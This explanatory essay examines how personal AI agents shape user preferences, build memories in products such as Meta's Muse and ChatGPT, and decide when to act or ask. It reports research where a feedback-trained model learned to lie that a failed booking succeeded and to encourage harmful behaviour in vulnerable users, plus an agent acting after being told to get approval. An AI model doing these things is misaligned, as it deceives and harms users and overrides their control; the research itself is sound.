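The agent now reserves 50 minutes for dinner, and the user takes 50 minutes to cook it. The agent's prediction is exact, although the user would have finished in 40 minutes without the buffer. Recording durations doesn't expose this, because the buffer has changed them. Removing the buffer would expose it, provided the user speeds up again.

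If the cook used 80% of the extra time, the stable buffer would be 50 minutes, and if they used all of it, the buffer would grow without limit. A safety margin would grow too. If the agent always added 2.5 minutes to the latest overrun, the buffer would settle at 25 minutes instead of 20, an increase of twice the margin.

If an agent averages all its dinners, its buffer rises more slowly toward 20 minutes. Starting from the original six, the buffer would reach about 18.5 minutes after a year of weekday cooking, and the user could easily miss such a gradual change.

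Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that change what they predict, which they call performative. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that results from using a model with settings θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on that data:

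PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again, as happens with the 20-minute buffer. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the model has a limited effect on the data. In the kitchen, an extra minute of buffer lengthens cooking by only half a minute, so each retraining halves the remaining distance to 20 minutes.

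A stable model does not always have the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. For one value of a known feature, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ, and the true probability is ½ + μ + εθ. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), which has the same form as 10/(1 − 0.5), but the average squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

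With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the stable model predicts heads 62.5% of the time, which matches how often the coin lands heads. The model with the lowest error predicts 66.7%, but the coin lands heads only 63.3% of the time. This model still has the lower error because its prediction makes the coin slightly more predictable, which outweighs the inaccuracy. An agent judged only on its predictions could likewise benefit from making its user more predictable.

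Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can also converge when the model's influence is large, provided that the data contain a "stable signal" and the model is suitably restrained. The guarantee covers the signal's direction, so an agent might learn which dinners take longer than others and still be wrong about how many minutes they take.

### Which preferences should count

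After a year of 50-minute slots, the user may have come to enjoy cooking slowly. The long slot suits their current preferences, but when they originally set aside half an hour, they might have wanted the other 20 minutes for something else. *Constructive Alignment* argues that aligning AI has to include measuring and governing its influence on people's preferences, instead of only matching the ones they already have. This leaves open which preferences should be the standard.

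*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem in systems that choose content for users. The simulated users started with similar tastes, which could shift depending on what the system showed them. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

The researchers compared a recommender that maximised engagement with the next item with one that used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. They scored the chosen items by the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and what the researchers call "natural" preferences, which the users would have developed with a random recommender.

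| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement because it moved users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. What users ended up with was worse than nothing when judged by their initial or natural preferences.

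The third recommender's results are unsurprising, since it was trained on the scores in the table. Predicting such shifts before a recommender is released, using a model of users learned only from past interactions, was harder. This model ranked the long-term recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm. It estimated that the ordinary one would score 1.28 on initial preferences and 2.05 on natural preferences, when the true scores were negative. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that recommenders would benefit from shifting preferences, so it doesn't show how often real recommenders do this.

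For a calendar agent, the natural preference would be the slot the user would choose without the agent. Records from before the user had the agent partly show this preference, but they become less useful as the user's life changes.

### Eight possible objectives

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) later formalised the question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions change the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores the results. Their version, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and θ, and each θ has its own reward function. The same 50-minute slot can therefore score well by the user's present preferences and badly by their old ones.

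In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, converting him produces a higher total once there are at least three steps. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist and the system uses only his initial preferences, it keeps him one. No course of action is best by both sets of preferences. The researchers call this normative ambiguity.

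They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Can lock in old preferences and leave the person unhappy later |
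| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Rules out better preferences than the natural ones, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, for the next step only | Makes the AI less capable, and can still reward harmful influence |
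| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that set, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing |

ParetoUD accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it looks for one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. The 50-minute slot would fail the first test if the user's earlier self preferred the shorter slot.

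Initial reward can lead to bad outcomes even though changing the person's preferences doesn't change the standard used to judge the AI's actions. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. The AI would keep encouraging him to write because his initial self wanted that, even though his later self would rate every step at −10.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. With a short enough horizon, converting Bob is no longer worthwhile. But a recommender that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait because it doesn't plan far enough to account for the trust it will lose.

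The deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system has a full account of the person's possible preferences and how they change. The objectives fail even with this information, so better preference learning would not remove the need to choose between them. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

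### What models learn from user feedback

Training language models on users' ratings can have similar effects. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on ratings from simulated users. In one task, which resembled a personal agent's work, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

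In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in users who rewarded it. It did so even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, and it behaved normally with the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

The researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. These experiments show what such training can produce under unfavourable conditions, because the researchers chose situations where they expected harm. They also acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic.

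Meta has since tested feedback training on real users, with milder results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a chatbot for answers likely to receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users gave to about one message in 1,000. They compared three versions that differed only in the weight on this reward, each with at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
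|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart when they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Like the model that learned to brake from the dashboard light, it had learned from something that accompanied the outcome without causing it. The paper's introduction says that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with the 28% increase scored 16% lower on helpfulness.

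Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a longer loop at Meta in *CharacterFlywheel*. They developed 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and used conversations with released versions to train later ones. Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch increased engagement in week-long tests.

Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Engagement depth among real users fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that the chat model had overfitted to the first reward model, and they now treat a score above 65% as a warning. This threshold guards against a false rise in engagement, but it can't show whether a real rise is good for users.

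Neither Meta experiment measured whether the chatbot changed what its users wanted. Other studies suggest that it could:

- In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for this in future. They made the choice immediately afterwards, so the effect may not last.
- *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the change in its title from a study of 12 sessions over three weeks.

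Feedback can also reward agreement unintentionally. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), 1,000 participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions. But feedback may not be what made a particular model sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites conflicting evidence on whether models are already sycophantic before they are trained on feedback. Han and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing three versions that had the same starting point.

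### From recommenders to personal agents

Many personal agents learn by writing notes about the user. This doesn't reward them for shifting anyone's preferences, so they don't automatically share the incentive to do so that Carroll and colleagues' recommenders have. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that autonomous agents may acquire hidden incentives to make users' preferences more predictable, but it supports this with argument rather than measurements. The warning applies more directly to an agent that learns which nudges work on its user, as Meta's Muse does.

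The language model inside an agent may also have been trained on other people's feedback. If that training taught the model to treat susceptible users differently, the agent's memory could help it recognise those users. Williams and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it on a personal agent with real users.

The 20-minute buffer can arise without such an incentive if the agent learns from past dinners and the cook responds to the slot. That part of the theory carries over most directly, although the cook's response of one half is an assumption. A calendar agent also influences the user more directly than a recommender does, because it changes their plan without persuading them of anything.

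Measuring the response would require varying the agent's adjustments at random. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) did something similar for conversation, varying how strongly an AI sought a relationship with each participant over 20 daily sessions. For cooking, researchers could give households different buffers for several months, then remove them and see whether dinner goes back to taking 40 minutes.

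## Changes made without telling the user

Some unannounced changes are more sudden than a buffer that grows slowly over a year, and some have nothing to do with what happened at dinner. The slot can change whenever there is a change in the evidence the agent has collected, the user model it has built from that evidence, or the software that uses this model to make the plan.

### Three ways to a longer slot

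After the six late dinners, the agent reserves 42 minutes. If each of the next ten dinners overruns by 20 minutes, the Bayesian formula raises the slot to about 48 minutes. No single dinner changes the slot by more than a minute and a half, so no single change seems worth mentioning, but within two working weeks the agent is reserving about six more minutes of the user's evening.

The agent can also change the cooking slot when nobody has cooked. Some agents tidy the user model in the background between conversations. This might shorten "weekday cooking takes about 40 minutes" to "cooking takes about 40 minutes", and the agent would then lengthen Sunday's slot even though it had never recorded a Sunday dinner.

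The maker might also replace the language model. Suppose the stored entry is "dinner overruns by about 10 minutes, and the user dislikes being late". The old model might treat one minute late as three times as bad as one minute to spare and reserve 42 minutes, while the new model might treat it as nine times as bad and reserve 44.

| Cause of the change | New dinners on record | Stored entry | Software that reads it |
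|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Yes | Usually changes | Same |
| Background rewrite | Not necessarily | Changes | Same |
| Replacement by the maker | Not necessarily | May stay the same | Different |

A user can't tell from the calendar alone whether a stored preference was rewritten or a new model interpreted the old one differently. A history of the stored preference would reveal only the rewrite. To detect a change in interpretation, the maker could run the old and new models on the same user's stored preferences before the switch and compare the resulting plans.

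### What Muse does between conversations

Meta's Muse revises its user model every hour, according to a TIME investigation summarised in Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise*. The hourly update draws on the chats, messages and emails Muse has accessed, and a separate nightly analysis covers that day's conversations. Muse can infer goals the user hasn't stated and identify which prompts work best on that user. One example in Meta's internal material is a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 pm.

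WIRED reported on 3 October 2026 that Muse had copied out its own software files when Karan Joshi, an independent security researcher, asked it to in an ordinary chat. The files contained an instruction to create "a page for every person in the user's life", including family, colleagues and people the user only follows online. According to Infobae's *Muse, la IA de Meta, usa los datos de los usuarios* (2026), these pages have fixed headings, such as the history of the relationship and unfinished matters, and can record birthdays, shared savings goals and past arguments. If a user complained to Muse about a row with their partner over a late dinner, Muse could record it on the partner's page.

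Joshi's files show what Meta tells Muse to do, which may differ from what Muse does for a given user. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it* reports that Muse gave a "surprisingly sparse" answer when the reporter asked what it had stored. The instructions also discourage guessing, treating an invented detail on someone's page as worse than a gap. It is unclear how this fits with inferring unstated goals, which always involves some guessing.

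Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. It said Muse remembers information users choose to share so that it can be more helpful. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts told WIRED that any useful agent needs context about its user and the people around them. For example, Muse can recognise that an invoice comes from a plumber the user hired before. That is a good reason to remember the plumber, but it is less clear that someone who connects their email has chosen to share a conclusion about when they are easiest to persuade.

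Muse agents can also share lessons, including which types of nudge are persuasive. Meta says it removes identifying information from these lessons before using them. One user's agent could still change its behaviour because of what worked on other people, and the reason would not appear in that user's own records.

Users can inspect much of what Muse stores. Business Today reports that they can open its files and session logs. Arab 48's *ميوز" من "ميتا" ينشئ ملفات تفصيلية عن أفراد العائلة والأصدقاء والزملاء* (2026) cites Meta support documents saying that users can also edit the memory files directly. Thomas's *Muse* reports that the developer Peter James examined the files in one Muse environment and found that background tasks check new information against the original messages and keep references to them. A user who thought to check an entry about 42-minute dinners could use such references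 to trace it to its evidence.

### From a list to a summary in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's first memory feature saved separate items to a list, only during a conversation and usually after a strong cue. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which builds memories from past chats. In June 2026 it began rolling out a system based on dreaming, in which users review a written summary of what ChatGPT has learned.

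OpenAI's *Dreaming* presents these changes mainly as a way to fix outdated entries. If a user has said they are going to Singapore in July, the process can later change the entry to say that they went. Few people would want a notification about that. But the same process can also turn "dinner has been late this week" into "you usually eat late", which is a new claim about the user.

Some users objected when OpenAI replaced the list of saved memories with a summary. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one person says they had used the list as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found the change very disruptive. ChatGPT keeps rewriting the summary, so they can't rely on its wording to stay the same. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the list.

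The summary may also leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. A separate feature, Sources, can appear below an answer and list the chats, files or emails that contributed to it, but it may not show every factor either. If neither mentions late dinners, ChatGPT may still have taken them into account.

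### What ChatGPT saved without a request

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues examined 2,050 entries from the older list. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their data under the EU's data protection law and donated it. The entries came from 65 of them. An explicit request to remember or forget something preceded 84 entries, or 4%. ChatGPT created the other 96% without one.

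Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same share, 95.4%, in 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. By contrast, OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details the user has "explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", though other OpenAI documentation says that ChatGPT can save useful details without being asked.

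Both studies identified requests by searching the user's message for words such as "remember", "save" and "store". This method would have missed a clear instruction like "from now on, keep your answers short", and could have counted a question about a grocery store as a request. The 4% figure is therefore rough, but the overall result would change only if the searches had missed a great many requests.

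ChatGPT sometimes displays a notice when it saves an entry, so users may know about entries they didn't request. Zaman and Hoque couldn't tell from the donated data how often users had seen the notice. In their own tests, it didn't always appear.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the entries and checked samples by hand. They found that 52% contained something about the user's state of mind. The table breaks those entries down by category, with examples from the paper. The shares add up to more than 100% because an entry can belong to several categories.

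| What the entry describes | Share of these entries (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Desires | 73 | Wants to make meaningful changes in his life |
| Intentions | 16 | Wants to focus on improving self-regulation |
| Emotions | 14 | Has been feeling lonely at times |
| Beliefs | 11 | Relies on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach |
| Knowledge | 7 | Has learned what a Gantt chart is |
| Perceptions | 7 | Finds that marijuana helps them slow down |
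| Non-literal remarks | 2 | Says their hair looks like a basket of bananas |

Desires appear in about 38% of all entries, and an agent can easily get them wrong. After one participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". That is probably true, but the participant could have been making a playlist for someone else.

According to the paper's abstract, 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what users had said. That figure seems to be the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's messages or earlier memories. An entry could score well on this measure and still be false, since "user likes Nirvana" and "user hates Nirvana" differ by one word. GPT-4o also judged whether each entry followed from the user's history, which is a better guide. It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported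 and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have.

About 7% of the entries contained data in the categories the law treats as most sensitive, most often health, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless asked. The GPT-4o labels are less reliable for these categories, as they matched the researchers' own labels only 74% of the time in a sample.

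Zaman and Hoque also describe how a memory entry can outlast the situation it came from. People asked about a passing symptom, and ChatGPT saved it as an ongoing condition, such as a "persistent dry cough". Similarly, an assistant could save a request for a quick dinner recipe on one busy evening as a lasting preference for quick recipes. Their claim that memory disproportionately retains high-risk health details is less convincing, because by their own scoring 3.6% of entries carried a high or extreme privacy risk, the same share as for conversations.

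### A thermostat that set its own schedule

The Nest thermostat was changing its own settings long before these agents existed. It went on sale in 2011 and learned a heating and cooling schedule from its owners' adjustments and from sensors in the home. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), by Rayoung Yang and Mark Newman, draws on interviews with 23 people about living with a Nest and a three-week diary study with ten of them.

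Participants liked the Nest overall but found its learning less useful and less intuitive than they had expected, mainly because the thermostat couldn't tell the intent behind what it sensed. Someone who turned up the heat because they had a cold gave it the same signal as someone who wanted a warmer house all winter. A number of participants found workarounds that prevented unwanted changes and let them enjoy the rest of the product, rather than trying to teach the thermostat better.

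A user might work around a calendar agent by entering a false dinner time. The calendar would then look settled, and the agent would learn from entries the user made up to control it.

Yang and Newman proposed letting people flag an occasion as an exception, so that the device wouldn't learn from it. They also suggested that people should come to understand such a device through ordinary use. Their study was small, and people who had an early smart thermostat were probably more interested in technology than most, so a household that didn't choose its agent might give up on it sooner.

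### Logs, reasons and corrections

Reporting a change to the user when it affects a plan would help more than logging every change. Muse already keeps a log of its actions, and ChatGPT offers a version history of saved memories on some subscription plans. But a process that runs every hour could add 720 entries to a log in a month, and hardly anyone would read them.

The agent would also have to add up small changes. If it notified the user only when a single dinner moved the slot by five minutes, it would say nothing while the slot grew from 42 minutes to 48. It would send one message, after the sixth of the ten longer dinners, if it instead compared each slot with the last length it had reported to the user.

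Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). An hourly rewrite of the user model does neither, but it may influence many later emails and purchases.

A log is more useful if it gives a reason for each rule. If an entry reads "Dinner is now 42 minutes because the last six weekday dinners ran late", the user can see which evenings the agent relied on and point out that their child was helping on all six. A list of sources like ChatGPT's shows what contributed to an answer but not how the model interpreted each source, so it could look the same after the maker replaced the model.

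Users can edit ChatGPT's summary or highlight a passage and correct it, but they can only fix errors they can see, not errors in anything the summary omits. ChatGPT also keeps updating what it derives from past chats, so users have to trust that later updates will keep the correction.

Another option, "Don't mention this again", reduces future references to a piece of information but leaves its source in place. A calendar agent could stop mentioning the late dinners but keep reserving 42 minutes because of them. It would then be harder to correct than before, because it would no longer explain why it reserved the time.

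### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a conversation may not delete what ChatGPT learned from it. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, which first announced the feature, already warned users about this. The current help page sets out what each control removes:

| What the user does | What it removes or stops | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat | A saved memory made from it |
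| Deletes a saved memory | Its use in future answers | The original chat, and a log for up to 30 days |
| Turns off references to chat history | What ChatGPT remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and any saved memories |
| Turns memory off | Personalisation from memory | Past chats, from which ChatGPT may build new memories if the user turns it on again |
| Disconnects an app | Future access to the app | Past chats that used its content |

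To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared it, and any other copies in the summary, files or connected apps. In the dinner buffer example, deleting the six calendar entries could leave "weekday cooking, 42 minutes" in the user model. If the user deleted only that line from the model, the next background update could recreate the buffer from the six dinners still in the calendar.

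TIME found that asking Muse, Meta's AI agent, to forget something doesn't necessarily remove the original message. Xataka's *Muse es el nuevo agente IA de Meta* reports that Meta also instructs Muse not to warn users that such messages may still be visible. A user could therefore think the information was gone when it was still in the chat.

Later memory entries may also build on earlier ones. Dash and colleagues suggest this because the overlap in wording was 70% when they compared entries with the current conversation alone, but 84% when they compared them with the user's full history, including past memories. This evidence is weak, since a longer text will contain more matching words anyway. But if entries do build on earlier ones, deleting a wrong entry would leave others that depended on it.

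Their own remedy, Attribution Shield, is meant to prevent the entry. It warns users what ChatGPT might infer from a question and suggests a less personal version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 questions, the researchers judged nearly all the new versions more private, and about nine in ten still got a useful answer. This approach suits questions with general answers, but it wouldn't suit a calendar agent, which needs personal details such as who eats dinner late.

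The other people in the user's files have none of these controls. Infobae points out that only the person who installed Muse can erase its memory or disconnect the services that feed it data. The partner whose page records the row over dinner can't correct the account and may not know the page exists.

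## When an agent should act, ask or undo

A user who finds a wrong entry can correct it, but the agent may already have acted on it. Asking first would avoid some of these mistakes. But every question takes the user's time, and an agent that asked about everything would save its user little work.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

Suppose, with illustrative values, that lengthening a cooking slot scores 5 points if the user wants the change and −10 if they don't, perhaps because it delays a phone call. Asking the user subtracts 1 point whatever the answer, and leaving the slot alone scores 0. Let p be the probability that the user wants the change.

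| Agent's choice | User wants the change | User doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 5 | −10 | 15p − 10 |
| Ask and follow the answer | 4 | −1 | 5p − 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking beats doing nothing when 5p − 1 is above zero, so when p is above 20%. Acting beats asking when

15p − 10 > 5p − 1,

which means p has to be above 90%. Between the two thresholds, the agent should ask. At 90%, a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 points exactly matches the 1 point that a question costs.

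This way of deciding comes from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can take the next step. Horvitz compared the expected value of acting, starting a dialogue and doing nothing, which gives one threshold for starting a dialogue and a higher one for acting. His example was LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings.

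For the late dinners, p is the probability that the user wants a longer slot, which is lower than the probability that dinner will run late. If the agent is 95% sure that dinner will run late, and there is a 60% chance the user would then want more time, p is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. On average, asking would gain 1.85 points and acting would lose 1.45. An agent that mistakenly used 95% as p would lengthen the slot without asking.

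### Stakes, reversal and misplaced confidence

The decision depends on the probability p that a change is right, the benefit b of a right change, the harm h of a wrong one and the burden c that a question puts on the user. The agent should ask once p is above c/b and act without asking once p is above 1 − c/h.

| Situation | b | h | c | Ask above | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 10 | 1 | 20% | 90% |
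| A wrong change does ten times the harm | 5 | 100 | 1 | 20% | 99% |
| The user can easily undo a wrong change | 5 | 2 | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| The question interrupts something important | 5 | 10 | 3 | 60% | 70% |
| The question waits for a quiet moment | 5 | 10 | 0.2 | 4% | 98% |

With the original benefit and harm, the agent should never ask if asking subtracts more than 3.3 points. It should instead act if p is above two thirds and otherwise do nothing.

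An undo button reduces the harm only if the user notices the mistake. If users notice half of the wrong changes, and the other half still do 10 points of harm each, the average harm is 6 points and the threshold for acting rises from 50% to 83%. An agent that changes things without telling the user therefore has less reason to rely on an undo button.

These thresholds also assume that the agent's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it is right nine times in ten when it is 90% sure. Suppose it is 95% sure but right only 70% of the time. It will act, expecting to gain 4.25 points, but will gain only 0.5 on average, whereas asking would have gained 2.5.

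Underconfidence loses fewer points than overconfidence. If the agent's confidence is 85% but it is right 95% of the time, it will ask and gain 3.75 points on average, when acting would have gained 4.25. A needless question can never lose more than 1 point, whereas acting when the user would have refused is 9 points worse than asking. If an agent's calibration is unknown, it should therefore lean towards asking.

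### A calendar agent with two thresholds

Maes and Kozierok let users set the thresholds themselves in *Learning Interface Agents* (1993), six years before Horvitz's paper. Their MIT calendar agent made a suggestion if its confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold, and acted without approval above a higher "do-it" threshold. Users could set both separately for each kind of action, so they could require more confidence for actions that were harder to reverse. They could also ask for a report of what the agent had done on its own and tell it not to repeat an action.

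Kozierok and Maes suggested a further condition, that the agent should act alone only on meetings at least a certain time away. This would also give the user a chance to spot a mistake before it mattered.

The agent calculated its confidence from the five most similar past situations:

(1 − (distance to closest match that agrees / number that agree) / (distance to closest match that disagrees / number that disagree)) × share of the five that are close enough to count.

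Suppose the user accepted four similar meetings, the closest at a distance of 2, and declined one at a distance of 4. The agent's confidence that the user will accept the new meeting is then (1 − 0.5/4) × 1, or 0.875. This score increases with the strength of the evidence, but it doesn't mean that the agent will be right 87.5% of the time. Setting the threshold to 0.9 therefore wouldn't guarantee 90% accuracy.

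The researchers showed users a graph of the agent's past predictions that included its confidence in each one and whether it had been right. Users could then choose a confidence threshold above which mistakes had been rare.

Maes and Kozierok tested seven of these agents on several months' worth of simulated meetings. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. The papers show this in graphs and don't give an overall accuracy or the number of wrong predictions that would have passed a particular confidence threshold. They expected agents to take longer to learn from real users, who are less consistent than simulated ones.

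### Training an agent to ask

Language models tend to assume what a user wants instead of asking. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they can learn to ask. In a text-based simulation, an agent prepares breakfast for one of 16 simulated users, each with about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or coffee before food. An average of 5.5 of these preferences apply to any given breakfast. The agent can ask anything at any point, and a language model answers on the user's behalf.

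Their training method, Reflection-DPO, uses a "teacher" model that is given the user's preferences and a "student" that isn't. When the two would act differently, the student writes a question that might have led it to the teacher's action. If the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, for example, the student might ask about toppings. The researchers keep the question as a training example if it makes the student sufficiently more likely to choose the teacher's action. They then train the student to favour these questions and suitable teacher actions over what it would otherwise have done.

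The table shows results for simulated users who were not in the training data. All the agents used the same model, Llama 3.1 70B.

| Agent | Preferences met (%) | Questions per breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6 | 0 |
| ReAct (reasons in writing before acting) | 36.8 | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9 | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8 | 22.4 |
| Teacher, given the preferences | 65.5 | 0 |

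Reflection-DPO did almost as well with new users as with those it had trained on (44.1%), so it had learned something general about asking. But even the teacher met only about two thirds of the preferences. It sometimes made mistakes that no question would have prevented, such as toasting the bread and then failing to butter it.

Whether the extra questions were worthwhile depends on how heavily they are penalised, and the training did not penalise them. Reflection-DPO met 6.1 percentage points more of the preferences than ReAct, or about a third of a preference per breakfast, and asked about seven more questions. With the point values used for the cooking slot, replacing a wrong choice with a right one adds 15 points, so the extra preferences met would add about 5 points per breakfast and the extra questions would subtract about 7.

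However, the agent didn't carry the user's answers over to later breakfasts. If it stored them, as the PAHF agent does, the benefit of asking the same questions could make up for the burden by the second breakfast, as long as the user still wanted the same things.

### Correct help that still costs trust

The calculation so far gives a correct change the same benefit whether or not the agent asked first. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) found that people may not value the two cases equally. Its 30 participants, all familiar with language models, read 14 scenarios, including four week-long logs of an agent's work.

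In one log, a user tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a language review session to the calendar. The agent asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking, although the session fits the user's schedule. When the quality of the work was the same, participants chose agents that respected the user's wishes about approval in 88.3% of comparisons.

Participants also rated their trust on a five-point scale. Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an agent stopped respecting those wishes, and rose by 1.27 when the agent started respecting them again. In the log where an agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the last action as appropriate.

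If bypassing the user loses t points even when the change is right, acting is worth 15p − 10 − t and beats asking only when p is above 0.9 + t/10. At t = 1, this threshold reaches 100%. So if a user minds being bypassed as much as being asked, the agent should never act without asking, however sure it is.

In that log, though, the agent broke an explicit instruction, which is worse than lengthening a slot nobody had mentioned. Also, participants judged a fictional agent, so the results don't show how much trust they would lose in one that had been managing their own calendar for months.

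Timing also made a large difference. Participants accepted correct help in 26.7% of cases when it competed with work in progress. They accepted help prepared while the user was away in 97.8% of cases, even though it needed correcting the next morning. When nothing competed for the user's resources and the help took only ten minutes to review, 64.4% still preferred to have it later. A calendar agent could ask about cooking times on Sunday afternoon instead of while the user is cooking.

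Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of language model and agent software on simulated users over 7 to 10 days. They distinguish three levels of intervention: preparing something without presenting it, suggesting it, and carrying it out. The models' average rates of choosing the user's preferred level ranged from 39% to 52%. If the scoring used all three levels equally, choosing at random would match about a third of the time.

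Automatic evaluation may miss this problem. Language-model judges rated Claude Opus 5 at 4.72 out of 5 for understandability and 4.60 for competence, two aspects of trust, even though it chose the right level only 52.4% of the time. The judges' trust ratings mostly followed how well an agent had done the task.

### Corrections that become rules

An agent can turn a user's answer into a rule so that it doesn't have to keep asking the same question. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for people who organise university seminars. It emails speakers, tracks replies and assigns dates. It turns the organiser's edits and answers into written policies, email templates and "stop hooks" (rules for when to pause and ask). The organiser can read and edit all three.

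In the paper's example, a professor asks to give her talk over Zoom. No policy covers this, so the agent asks the organiser, who says Zoom is allowed. The system adds a policy, so it can agree to the same request from another speaker without asking the organiser again.

The system also lets organisers rehearse with simulated speakers before it sends any real email. Ten participants did this on two consecutive days and rated their comfort with handing over tasks. The average rating rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8 out of 7 for drafting emails, and from about 3 to 4.3 for sending them without approval. Participants remained wary of letting the agent send emails to clarify something, because these seldom follow a policy. One said they would let the agent act more independently if it consistently did things correctly.

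In a separate test on 100 scenarios, the system was 93% accurate at recognising messages that its policies didn't cover, compared with 88% without access to the policies. These figures don't show how many errors were needless questions and how many were unusual requests that the system treated as routine, which would be more serious.

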